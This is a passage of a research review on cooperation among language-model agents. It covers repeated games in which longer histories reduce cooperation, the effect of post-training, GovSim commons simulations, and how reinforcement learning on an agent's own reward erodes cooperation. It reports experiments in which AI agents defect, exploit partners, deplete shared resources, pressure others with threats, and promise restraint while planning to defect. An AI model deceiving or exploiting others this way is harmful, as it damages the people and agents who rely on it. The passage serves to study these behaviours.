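Liu and colleagues propose that a long record fills the prompt with old defections, and that the model then follows the established pattern instead of planning for the future. To look for this change, they counted words in more than 378,000 written explanations. At eighty visible rounds, forward-looking terms such as "long-term" and "mutual benefit" made up 50 per cent of the matched words in the immune combinations and 34 per cent in the others. As the record grew, words about risk and betrayal did not become more frequent, but cooperative words became rarer, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

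Word counts can't show whether the language of mutual benefit came before the cooperation or after it. A model whose partner has cooperated for eighty rounds may well write about mutual benefit, whatever caused the cooperation. The researchers therefore intervened in several ways.

One intervention kept the record at eighty rounds but changed its contents. The models playing the trust game saw 78 invented rounds of mutual cooperation, followed by their two most recent real rounds.

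| Trust game, cooperation in per cent | Two real rounds only | Eighty real rounds | Two real rounds after 78 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

In the last two columns, all five models cooperated more with the invented record than with only two rounds visible, so length alone does not explain the results, and a long record can also support cooperation. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time after a purely cooperative invented record and 3.1 per cent after one that mixed cooperation with defection.

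This is the strongest evidence in the study. It shows that the content of the record affects the models' behavior, but it doesn't show that the models ignored future rounds. A model that only continues the pattern it reads would behave the same way, and so would a sensible player who trusts a partner with a good history.

In a second intervention, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 explanations from the public goods game, selected for forward-looking reasoning. With eighty visible rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Cooperation also rose in two games that were not in the training data, from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent in the traveler's dilemma.

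The transfer makes it unlikely that Mistral only memorized an action label. But about 98 per cent of the strongly forward-looking explanations in the collection these examples came from ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught Mistral to cooperate as much as to look ahead. A comparison with equally cooperative explanations written in a different style would help separate the two effects. The tuned model also played only against copies of itself. It may have become an unconditional cooperator, which would remove the memory curse but make the model easy to exploit.

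The third test removed written reasoning. With eighty visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. The largest change was in Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the decline, because explanations often list past defections and so make retaliation easier to justify.

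The effect of reasoning on cooperation depends on the game, even within one model. With eighty visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B cooperated less with reasoning in the traveler's dilemma (35.3 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent without it) but contributed more with reasoning in the public goods game (53.0 per cent, against zero). Without reasoning, Gemma's contribution rate is 79.2 per cent with three visible rounds but zero with two and with five, and Llama-3.3-70B's trust rate is 60.9 per cent with three but 100 per cent with two and with five. Both three-round rates are much closer to the models' rates with reasoning, which suggests that something else differed in those runs.

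### Robust or merely unresponsive?

Gemma cooperated in 100 per cent of rounds when it played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Neither copy ever saw a defection, so this result can't show how Gemma would treat a defector.

Gemma's cooperation depended on whether the prompt offered a view of past rounds. When it offered none, Gemma reasoned its way to defection 97 per cent of the time. When it offered at least one, Gemma cooperated in every round, including the first, when there was no history to see yet. Gemma may have inferred that reciprocity is possible only if players can observe one another, or it may have reacted to the sentence in the prompt that mentions a history.

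Liu and colleagues argue that the stronger models notice defection and override it. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B mentioned defection in up to about 90 per cent of their explanations and still cooperated at high rates. But a model can mention defection only to explain why it would be a bad idea, and in a run without defections, the models have none to override.

Runs that fall slightly short of full cooperation are more informative. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B contributed 97.9 per cent of the time in the public goods game with eighty visible rounds. That rate amounts to about 30 refusals to contribute over a full 500-round game with three players, and the group kept cooperating despite them. In one explanation, the model interpreted its own contribution as a signal to a player who had just defected. The group tolerated occasional defection, but a player that deliberately defected once in a while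 might also benefit from that tolerance.

An experimenter could distinguish robust cooperation from unresponsive cooperation by inserting defections into an otherwise cooperative game. An unresponsive agent would keep cooperating whether its partner defected once or twenty times in a row. A robust agent would stop cooperating during the long run and resume once the defections ended.

### Post-training makes the decline steeper

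In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues compared the base, SFT and preference-tuned models to find out when in training the decline appears. They measured the change in cooperation, averaged over the six two-action games, when the visible record grew from two rounds to forty.

| Training stage | Average change, in points | Standard deviation across families | Families with a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
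| Base | −1.2 | 3.9 | 2 of 7 |
| SFT | −8.1 | 5.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Preference-tuned | −10.9 | 6.4 | 7 of 7 |

Most of the additional decline is already present after demonstration tuning (SFT). The SFT models lose 6.9 points more than the base models, and preference tuning adds another 2.8 points.

These differences are uncertain because there are only seven families. Based on the spread between families, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between SFT and base models is about −13.7 to −0.2 points, and for the difference between preference-tuned and base models it is about −16.7 to −2.8. The interval for the step from SFT to preference tuning includes zero, so that last increase may be due to chance.

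Some of the contrast arises because several base models barely change their behavior in any condition. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 almost always contributed to the public good before post-training, and their average change with a longer record was between 0 and 1.4 points. Excluding those three families narrows the gap but does not remove it. The remaining base models declined by 2.7 points, the SFT models by 7.3 and the preference-tuned models by 9.0.

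In six of the seven families, post-trained versions lose more points with the longer record than their base model does. The exception is InternLM2, whose base model loses 7.6 points while its two later versions lose less than 3. Post-training therefore doesn't always cause the extra decline.

Cooperation can also decline more steeply without being lower on average. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron through seven stages of training. In all six versions after the base model, cooperation fell more as the record grew than it did in the base model. Yet one late stage, reinforcement learning on instruction following, raised average cooperation with both short and long records. A developer who checked only whether average cooperation had recovered would have missed the continuing sensitivity to history.

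### Giving different models the same past

In self-play, a model responds to a history that its own copies produced. If an SFT model defects slightly more often than its base model, its copies also respond to the extra defections, so the two versions soon face different situations. To remove this feedback, Liu and colleagues saved records from public goods games and asked the SFT and preference-tuned models for a single new decision. They either showed or hid the record, and told the models either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability.

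| Contribution rate in per cent | Record hidden | Record shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, game may continue | 58.2 | 41.9 | −16.3 |
| Preference-tuned, game may continue | 63.4 | 41.4 | −22.0 |
| SFT, last round | 51.5 | 35.8 | −15.7 |
| Preference-tuned, last round | 46.6 | 34.6 | −12.0 |

Models contributed less in all four cases when they saw the record, so feedback between copies isn't needed to produce a decline. The preference-tuned models reacted more strongly than the SFT models when the game might continue and less strongly in the last round. The reversal is 9.4 points, but its 97.5 per cent interval runs from −24.3 to +2.5, and two of the seven families show the opposite.

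The standard deviation of the record's effect is between 12 and 32 points across families, so some models barely reacted or even contributed more. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt. This test left out the base models, so it can't confirm that post-training strengthens the reaction to identical records, and the evidence for that claim comes from self-play.

### When one player defects

Copies of a model tend to share its habits, so cross-play between different models is a harder test of whether cooperation lasts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired four models in every combination and had each pair play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, repeated ten times. When the models answered directly, any two of the three larger ones cooperated in every round. Every pairing that included Llama-3-8B, which defects almost constantly in this version of the game, ended in mutual defection.

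The larger partner lost very little to the defector, Llama-3-8B, before it stopped cooperating. These pairings averaged between 0.07 and 0.09 on the researchers' scale from 0 (constant defection) to 2 (constant cooperation). Even if the larger model did all of the cooperating, a score of 0.09 means it cooperated in about three of the 50 rounds. It would earn 47 points, just below its security level of 50, and Llama-3-8B would earn 62. Two models that cooperate in every round earn 150 each.

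Both players therefore score far below what they could have, but neither gains much at the other's expense. The larger model stopped cooperating in time to protect itself, as a conditional cooperator should. The result is lost cooperation rather than exploitation, because the larger model still gets 47 points, while an unconditional cooperator would get nothing.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the larger model as choosing a best response, but copying the partner's last move would look almost the same. They also call the effect contagious, although defection in a two-player game can only reach the other player. Contagion in the usual sense requires a third player that changes its behaviour because the second one did.

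That is more likely in groups. In a pair, retaliation hurts only the defector, but a player who stops contributing to a public goods game also hurts everyone who is still contributing, and they may stop in turn. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues built groups of three copies of a model in which some members saw two past rounds and others saw eighty.

| Group contribution rate in per cent | All see two rounds | One sees eighty | Two see eighty | All see eighty |
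|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 |

The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit the idea that a long-memory member lowers a group's contributions. The results for Llama-4-Scout don't, since its mixed groups contributed more than either kind of uniform group.

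When cooperation breaks down, some members can also end up exploiting others. In the GPT-OSS-20B groups with two long-memory members, the third member contributed 37.7 per cent of the time and the other two 5.0 per cent. At those rates, the third member earns about 0.86 points a round and each of the others 1.19. The third member could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by never contributing. The other two gained their advantage by giving up on cooperation sooner, without having been trained to exploit anyone.

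In a similar experiment with the trust game, the player with the longer memory cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner. But that player always had the second role, and the two roles have different payoffs, so some of the gap may come from the role.

### Tournaments and sudden changes of strategy

Tournaments test an agent against many kinds of behaviour. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, each strategy played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others, and tit-for-tat earned the highest total score. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it does well overall because it earns a lot with cooperators and loses little to defectors.

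*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested language models in the same format against 240 classical strategies. The models scored about as well as the best of those strategies. They rarely defected first, but they retaliated when provoked and would resume cooperation afterward. In another experiment, the models adjusted within a few rounds when the opponent switched strategy mid-game.

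The switch experiment is the more useful of the two for judging robustness, because an unresponsive cooperator would fail it. A tournament score depends heavily on who else takes part. Suppose a share *x* of the field always defects, the rest play tit-for-tat, and each match lasts ten rounds. Tit-for-tat then averages 30 − 21*x* points a match and constant defection averages 14 − 4*x*, so tit-for-tat does better unless defectors make up more than 94 per cent of the field. An unconditional cooperator would average 30 − 30*x* and beat constant defection until defectors exceed about 62 per cent. Even an agent that anyone could exploit would therefore place fairly well in a tournament where enough of the other players cooperate.

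Classical strategies also don't adapt to a particular model or exchange messages with it. A good result against them shows that a model can handle familiar patterns of defection, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform against an opponent that has practised against it.

### Cooperation in the last round

Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round of Affonso's ten-round games.

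Smaller open-weight models can be about as cooperative when told that a round is the last as when told that another is likely. In Liu and colleagues' test with scripted records, models told that the round was the last contributed to the public good 73.7 per cent of the time and donated 61.0 per cent of the time, averaged over all three training stages. When the models were told that another round was likely, the average contribution rate was 0.5 points lower and the average donation rate was 3.0 points higher.

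Cooperation in a known final round is better evidence of prosociality than cooperation in round two, because strategic patience can't explain it. It doesn't prove concern for others, since a model might be continuing the pattern in its record or failing to use the information that the game is ending. In the experiment with saved records, seeing the record lowered last-round contributions to a public goods game by 12 to 16 points on average, even though withholding earns more in that round whatever happened before. This suggests that past rounds have some influence, which either reciprocity or imitation could explain.

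Cooperation in the last round can support cooperation earlier on. Suppose an agent cooperates in round ten with probability *q*, but only if its counterpart cooperated in round nine. A selfish counterpart that defects in round nine gains 2 points immediately but gives up the chance to defect on a cooperator in round ten, which is worth 4*q* points on average. It therefore does at least as well by cooperating in round nine if *q* is at least 1/2. A rate of 57 per cent would be slightly above this threshold, provided that the agent withholds its cooperation after a defection. If the agent cooperates regardless, the counterpart has no reason to delay defecting until round ten.

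### Fixed and changing partners

This reasoning assumes that the same players keep meeting. If partners change, a player can defect on one partner and then play with others. Suppose eight players are paired at random in each round, recognize one another, and never again cooperate with anyone who has defected on them. A defector then meets its victim in only one of every seven later rounds, on average. Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 7/8, compared with 1/2 when partners are fixed. If the players can't recognize one another, they can't single out the defector for punishment.

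Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that human subjects who kept one partner for ten rounds cooperated more than those who met a new partner each round. Similarly, Tewolde and colleagues, cited in *The Memory Curse*, found that repetition sustains cooperation less well among language models when their co-players vary between rounds.

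The comparison with people is less direct for memory. Liu and colleagues liken their result to a human experiment by Ma and colleagues, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), in which cooperation was highest at an intermediate length of memory. But those subjects belonged to anonymous groups of eight and saw at most four past encounters, whereas the models met the same partners every time and saw up to eighty rounds. Four encounters is near the low end of the models' range, where GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was only starting to collapse and cooperation by most of the other models had not changed.

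## Shared resources that can collapse

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who stop cooperating can start again in the next round, because the payoffs stay the same. Players who share a fishery may not get that chance, because if they catch too much this month, fewer fish remain to breed, and everyone has to catch less next month to keep the stock from shrinking further.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a simulation of this problem that several later studies reuse.

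### How GovSim works

In the fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. All five usually run on the same model. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
2. A moderator announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. They can negotiate, but nothing binds them to their promises.
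3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything again. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months. The prompt instructs each agent to maximize its long-run income, without encouraging generosity or greed.

Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of common pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river.

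The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If the stock is *h*(*t*) and the remaining fish multiply by *g*, the threshold is

*f*(*t*) = max{*x* : *g*(*h*(*t*) − *x*) ≥ *h*(*t*)}

Since the fish double, the threshold is half the current stock. For a full lake it is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

In one month of a GPT-4 run, four agents caught 10 tons each and the fifth caught 9. That left 51 tons, which regrew to 100. One agent then proposed limiting the group to 40 tons a month. This limit would be safe but wasteful. The stock can't grow beyond 100 tons, so catching 40 tons instead of 50 would give up 10 tons a month without increasing the next month's stock.

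Catching too much has worse consequences. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons from a full lake and the others catch 10 each. The remaining 40 tons regrow to 80. If each of the five agents then catches 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60 and then to 20, and they empty the lake in month four. To prevent this, they have to notice that the sustainable catch has dropped from 10 tons each to 8.

### Why a selfish agent might hold back

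An agent can still gain by catching a little extra. If the other four agents each catch 10 tons from a full lake and one catches 11, 49 tons remain instead of 50, and these regrow to 98. To refill the lake, the group must leave 50 tons the following month, so it can catch only 48, two tons less than it otherwise could. If all five share that loss equally, the agent that took the extra ton loses 0.4 tons and gains 0.6 tons overall.

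This calculation assumes that the others make up the shortfall without retaliating. If they would retaliate by taking everything they could, a patient selfish agent would avoid overfishing early on. An agent that empties the lake in the first month while the others catch 10 tons each gets 60 tons, but it would get 120 over the year by also catching 10 tons a month. It might want to take everything in the last month, but the prompt mentions only "many months" and doesn't specify which is the last.

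In the benchmark model of *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), non-cooperative players sustain a shared energy reserve when they give the future the standard weight, and deplete it only when they give the future less weight. The paper therefore also treats overuse by language model agents as a self-defeating failure to coordinate.

Agents can thus preserve a resource without caring about one another. Agents that do care can still destroy it if they miscalculate its regrowth, fail to adjust when the stock falls, or expect the others to overfish.

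### Most models of 2024 exhausted the resource

Piatti and colleagues tested models from five developers, with five runs in each scenario. Only five models ever made a resource last twelve months, and none did so in every run. Most of the others exhausted it in the first month, which left each agent with an average of 20 units, compared with the 120 it could have collected if all the agents had limited their harvest every month. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the resource lasted twelve months.

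| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

A single run accounts for 20 points in each scenario, so small differences mean little. But GPT-4-turbo preserved the fish in every run and the grass in none, although the arithmetic was the same. Stable concern for others or stable selfishness would not easily explain that difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents reason about one quantity, fish, whereas in the other scenarios they must convert flocks into grass or widgets into polluted water.

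Agents can also sustain a resource for all twelve months and still use it poorly. In the fishery, neither GPT-4-turbo nor GPT-4o agents ever let the stock collapse, but GPT-4-turbo agents averaged 109 tons each and GPT-4o agents only 71.

### What discussion changes

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion step for the four models with the highest survival rates, harvests above the sustainable level became about 22 percentage points more common. Resources also lasted about one month less on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.109).

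The averages also hide large differences between models and scenarios. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o's river lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without it. In the fishery, GPT-4o never lost the stock, with or without discussion, while Qwen-110B's stock lasted 10.2 months without discussion and 6.6 with it. Discussion can't prevent a collapse in the first month, because the agents harvest before they talk.

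### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Some moral philosophers test an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it, an idea called universalization. Piatti and colleagues applied this by telling every agent in its prompt each month that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, an equal share of the sustainability threshold.

This one-sentence prompt increased survival by an average of four months and each agent's total harvest by 29 units. The fishery had always collapsed in the first month when the agents were Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B or Claude 3 Haiku, but with the prompt it lasted all twelve months in every run.

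The sentence also gives the agent the result of the hardest calculation. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to study coordination, omits the sentence because it already contains the reasoning that a coordination method should produce. A model that stays near a number in its prompt would also improve, without considering anyone else. An experimenter could separate these effects by including only the moral question or only the number in the prompt.

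Piatti and colleagues separately gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills. Models that calculated the sustainable harvest more accurately also kept the resource from collapsing for longer, with an R² of 0.76 when the question stated that everyone harvested equally and 0.82 when it didn't. Survival time correlated most closely with choosing a sustainable harvest when the model was asked alone, with an R² of 0.92. More capable models tend to do better across tasks, so these correlations don't prove that better arithmetic caused the resource to last.

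A model may be able to find the sustainable limit and still exceed it. When asked for the largest sustainable equal catch in the fishery, Llama-3-70B gave the right answer every time, but when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4 per cent of the time. In the pollution scenario, Claude 3 Opus calculated the limit correctly every time but chose a sustainable output in 10 per cent of cases.

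These models may not have calculated the limit before choosing. They may also have expected the others to overfish. If four agents each take 25 tons from a full lake, no fish remain whatever the fifth does, so restraint would reduce the fifth agent's catch without saving the fishery.

### The reproduction and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted twelve months in every run, while the fishery collapsed within two months with GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 always sustained the lake and caught almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini always emptied the lake in the first month, but with the universalization sentence it lasted all twelve months and caught the full 120 tons per agent.

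Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the fishery, in which agents shared a house where rubbish accumulated and each decided how much to remove at some sacrifice to itself. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, yet eight of eleven models lasted twelve months in every run of the house version, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. They suggest that models work harder to avoid a loss, and note that agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores.

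A simpler possible explanation is that the model tends to name large numbers, which would empty a lake but keep a house clean. Its success with the rubbish would then be weak evidence of concern for the other residents.

More recent models generally do much better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version of GovSim that also counts how many agents survive. The table gives averages for its standard condition. Efficiency is the group's total harvest as a percentage of the sustainable maximum.

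| Model | Rounds lasted, out of 12 | Surviving agents, out of 5 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 97.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 12.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.0 | 5.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.0 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 75.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 56.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |

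Five of the eight models kept everyone alive in every run, so agents no longer normally exhaust the resource in the standard game. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents never overharvested, but in every run they took only 70 per cent of what the resource could have supplied. They may have been cautious, or they may have tended to repeat one safe number.

### One agent that won't cooperate

Piatti and colleagues tested a harder case than a group of identical, competent agents. They let four GPT-4o agents manage a resource together for three months, then added a fifth. They told the newcomer that it wanted only to make money and didn't care whether any fish remained. In the fishery version, they also told each of the original four that it cared about its village and the people there.

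Across the three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent when a newcomer joined. The fishery still lasted twelve months in every run. The pasture had previously survived in 20 per cent of runs and the river in 40 per cent, but both now collapsed every time. In one successful fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after talking to the others. Since it was another copy of GPT-4o, it may have been unusually easy to persuade. An opponent trained to maximize its own reward might not reduce its catch.

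Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one agent in a group of four uncooperative from the start. The table's results with an uncooperative agent are averages over six kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months, all cooperative | With one uncooperative agent | Average months, all cooperative | With one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
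| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini groups had survived every run, but with an uncooperative agent they always collapsed, after 5.2 months on average. The results are clearest for the two GPT models because their groups never collapsed without such an agent. Mistral-7B's groups collapsed in the first month with or without one, so their results don't measure how much damage it did.

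The cooperative GPT groups harvested an average of 120 units per agent, or 10 a month. If the resource had its usual capacity of 100, one of the four agents could have taken 20 units every month while the others took 10, and the resource would still have recovered fully. The collapses therefore required either much larger harvests by the uncooperative agent or additional overuse by the others.

Overharvesting probably didn't benefit the uncooperative agent. In the GPT-4.1-mini groups, the average harvest per agent fell from 120 to 47.7 units, with a Gini coefficient of 0.3 (0 means equal harvests). If the three other agents harvested equal amounts, the uncooperative one got about 105 units and the others about 29 each. By this rough estimate, the uncooperative agent harvested less than it would have by cooperating. The others got close to the 25 units that an agent could expect by asking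 for everything in the first month.

The kind of behaviour also mattered. Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared all six kinds in fishery groups running on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Takes a large share early, leaving the others to adjust | Very fast collapse |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share, often while sounding cooperative | Very fast collapse |
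| Threats | Pressures the others into giving up resources | Moderate survival |
| Panic buying | Overharvests because it fears that others will | Moderate survival |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to defect | Longer survival |
| Punishment | Harms agents that break the rules, even at its own expense | Longest survival |

A deceptive agent does less damage at first because it has to appear cooperative. GovSim also limits what the agent can hide, since the moderator announces every harvest. The agent might do much more harm if nobody could check the harvests. Punishment damages the group least because it begins only after someone else overharvests. Classing it as uncooperative is debatable, since sanctions can also support restraint.

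An incompetent agent can have much the same effect as a selfish one. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent in groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents. Groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents had always survived, but the mixed groups lasted only 3.7 months on average. The smaller model overfished in the first month and cut back when the others explained the problem, but the stock had already shrunk.

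Four DeepSeek-V3 agents did better with the same partner. They temporarily caught less than their share, and the lake lasted twelve months in every run. When two of the five agents were GPT-4o-mini, the lake survived in one run but collapsed in two others, after three and four months. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, it usually collapsed after the first month. Whether a competent majority can rescue the group therefore depends on how much damage the others do before anyone can talk to them.

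### Altruists that take too little

Catching less protects the fish stock but can leave agents without enough to live on. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulate both dangers in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, consumes a fixed amount every round, and starves if its savings run out. The prompt doesn't explain how effort leads to payoffs, so agents must learn this from their own and their peers' results. They can pay to punish one another, and they vote on a shared rule each round.

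In this simulation, the stock regrows fastest when it is at half the lake's capacity. At that level, it grows by 5 per cent of capacity per round in the harsh environment and 15 per cent in the rich one, so a rich lake can support three times the harvest.

Gupta and colleagues first simulated agents that followed fixed rules. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups, which started with lower harvest limits, lasted longer than selfish ones. In the rich environment, selfish groups lasted longer than altruistic ones because the altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little to survive. Mixed groups did best there.

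The researchers then used language models, giving each agent a starting norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh environment, altruistic groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer than selfish groups of the same models. Smaller models overfished and collapsed early whichever norm they started with. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer with a selfish norm, because some altruistic groups took too little and starved.

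The statistical evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Each condition had only ten runs, and in the rich environment the effect of the starting norm did not differ significantly between models (*p* = 0.449). The choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival there, and the starting norm for 2 per cent. A run ended as soon as one agent starved, so a short survival time alone doesn't show whether the group took too much or too little.

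Mistral Large 3 may have had the same problem in the version of GovSim that counts surviving agents. Its games lasted 11.2 of the 12 rounds and its agents rarely overharvested, but only 1.6 of the five survived on average. These games would look successful in an evaluation that measured only how long the resource lasted.

Learning from successful peers doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither peer information nor a vote, 17.6 with peer information alone, and 27.1 with a vote alone. An agent that overfishes can look successful for several rounds, so peers that copy it may speed up the collapse.

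### Friends and enemies in the prompt

How the prompt describes the group may also change how much agents harvest. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with added statements about how each pair of agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. An attitude score of 1 meant kindness and affection, and −1 meant hostility and resentment. The experimenters told agents to consider these relationships in every decision but left the fishing rules unchanged.

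A score out of 100 summarized each condition, giving most weight to survival and to avoiding overuse. In three-agent groups running on GPT-4.1, scores were about 81 points higher when all attitudes were positive than when all were negative. Across four models and three kinds of relationship, positive groups did clearly better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The other two results, both from Qwen-3-32B, were uncertain, and in one of them the positive group scored 21 points lower.

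Most of the gap for GPT-4.1 appears to come from hostile relationships lowering its score. In five-agent groups, its score was close to the same whether the prompt stated only positive relationships or none at all. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes benefited substantially from positive relationships, but the gain depended on which pairs of agents the prompt mentioned. When all the stated influence was positive, its score rose by 41.0 points if the pairs formed a chain and by 0.3 if they formed a branching tree.

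A model that overfishes among enemies may still have concern for others. Its concern may depend on the relationship, it may expect hostile agents to overfish first, or it may be following the instruction to take hostility into account. These explanations fit the results for neutral relationships less well. In 11 of 12 comparisons, three-agent groups told that every relationship was neutral scored lower than groups told nothing about relationships, although the neutral description gave agents no reason to expect hostility.

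## Later training on negotiation or task reward

The agents in these simulations kept the same parameters throughout. But developers can keep training an agent after making it helpful, for example by rewarding it for the prices it negotiates or the tasks it completes. Such a reward usually counts only the owner's gains, and it can change how the agent treats everyone else.

### Why own-reward training lowers cooperation

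Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and its counterpart cooperates with probability *q*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Because defecting pays 1 + *q* points more than cooperating, the gradient, which is the rate at which the payoff changes as *p* rises, is

−(1 + *q*)

It is −1 if the counterpart is certain to defect and −2 if the counterpart is certain to cooperate. Because it is negative for every *q*, training makes the agent less cooperative whatever the counterpart does, and the decline is fastest when the counterpart is most cooperative.

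The training algorithm estimates this gradient from samples. Multi-agent GRPO updates each agent separately to raise its own reward, and scores each game against the average of comparable games. Suppose an agent plays four games against a cooperator, earning 3 points in each of the two games where it cooperates and 5 in each of the two where it defects. Each cooperative game scores 1.33 points below the average of the other three, and each game with a defection scores 1.33 above. The update therefore makes cooperation less likely. If the agent had cooperated in all four games, every score would be zero and nothing would change. A model that almost never defects may therefore keep cooperating for a while before it starts learning to defect.

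Training an agent against a copy of itself doesn't protect its cooperation. If both copies cooperate with probability *p*, each earns 1 + 3*p* − *p*², so both would earn more by cooperating more. But each update holds the other player's behaviour fixed, so it follows the gradient −(1 + *p*) and reduces cooperation. An agent would earn more if it alone cooperated less, but both earn less when both cooperate less.

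Developers can limit the loss of cooperation by penalizing an agent for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of weight *w*, the odds of cooperating settle at the starting odds multiplied by exp(−(1 + *q*)/*w*). Two copies that start out cooperating 95 per cent of the time would settle at about 76 per cent if *w* is 1, and below 0.1 per cent if *w* is 0.1. A heavier penalty reduces the fall in cooperation but does not prevent it.

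Repetition can change the direction, but only if the counterpart responds to what the agent does. Suppose the counterpart's chance of cooperating is higher by *r* after the agent cooperates than after it defects, and the agent values the next round at γ times the current one. If the counterpart looks only at the previous move and the agent ignores the past, the gradient becomes

−(1 + *q*) + γ*r*(4 − *p*)

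When both players always cooperate, this is positive only if *r* exceeds 2/(3γ), or 0.74 when γ is 0.9. A counterpart that ignores the past has an *r* of zero, so training against it pushes the agent towards defection whether the game lasts one round or a hundred. A habit of cooperating with everybody therefore doesn't protect against this kind of training, because it raises *q* without raising *r*, which increases the reward for defecting.

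### Every model family became greedy

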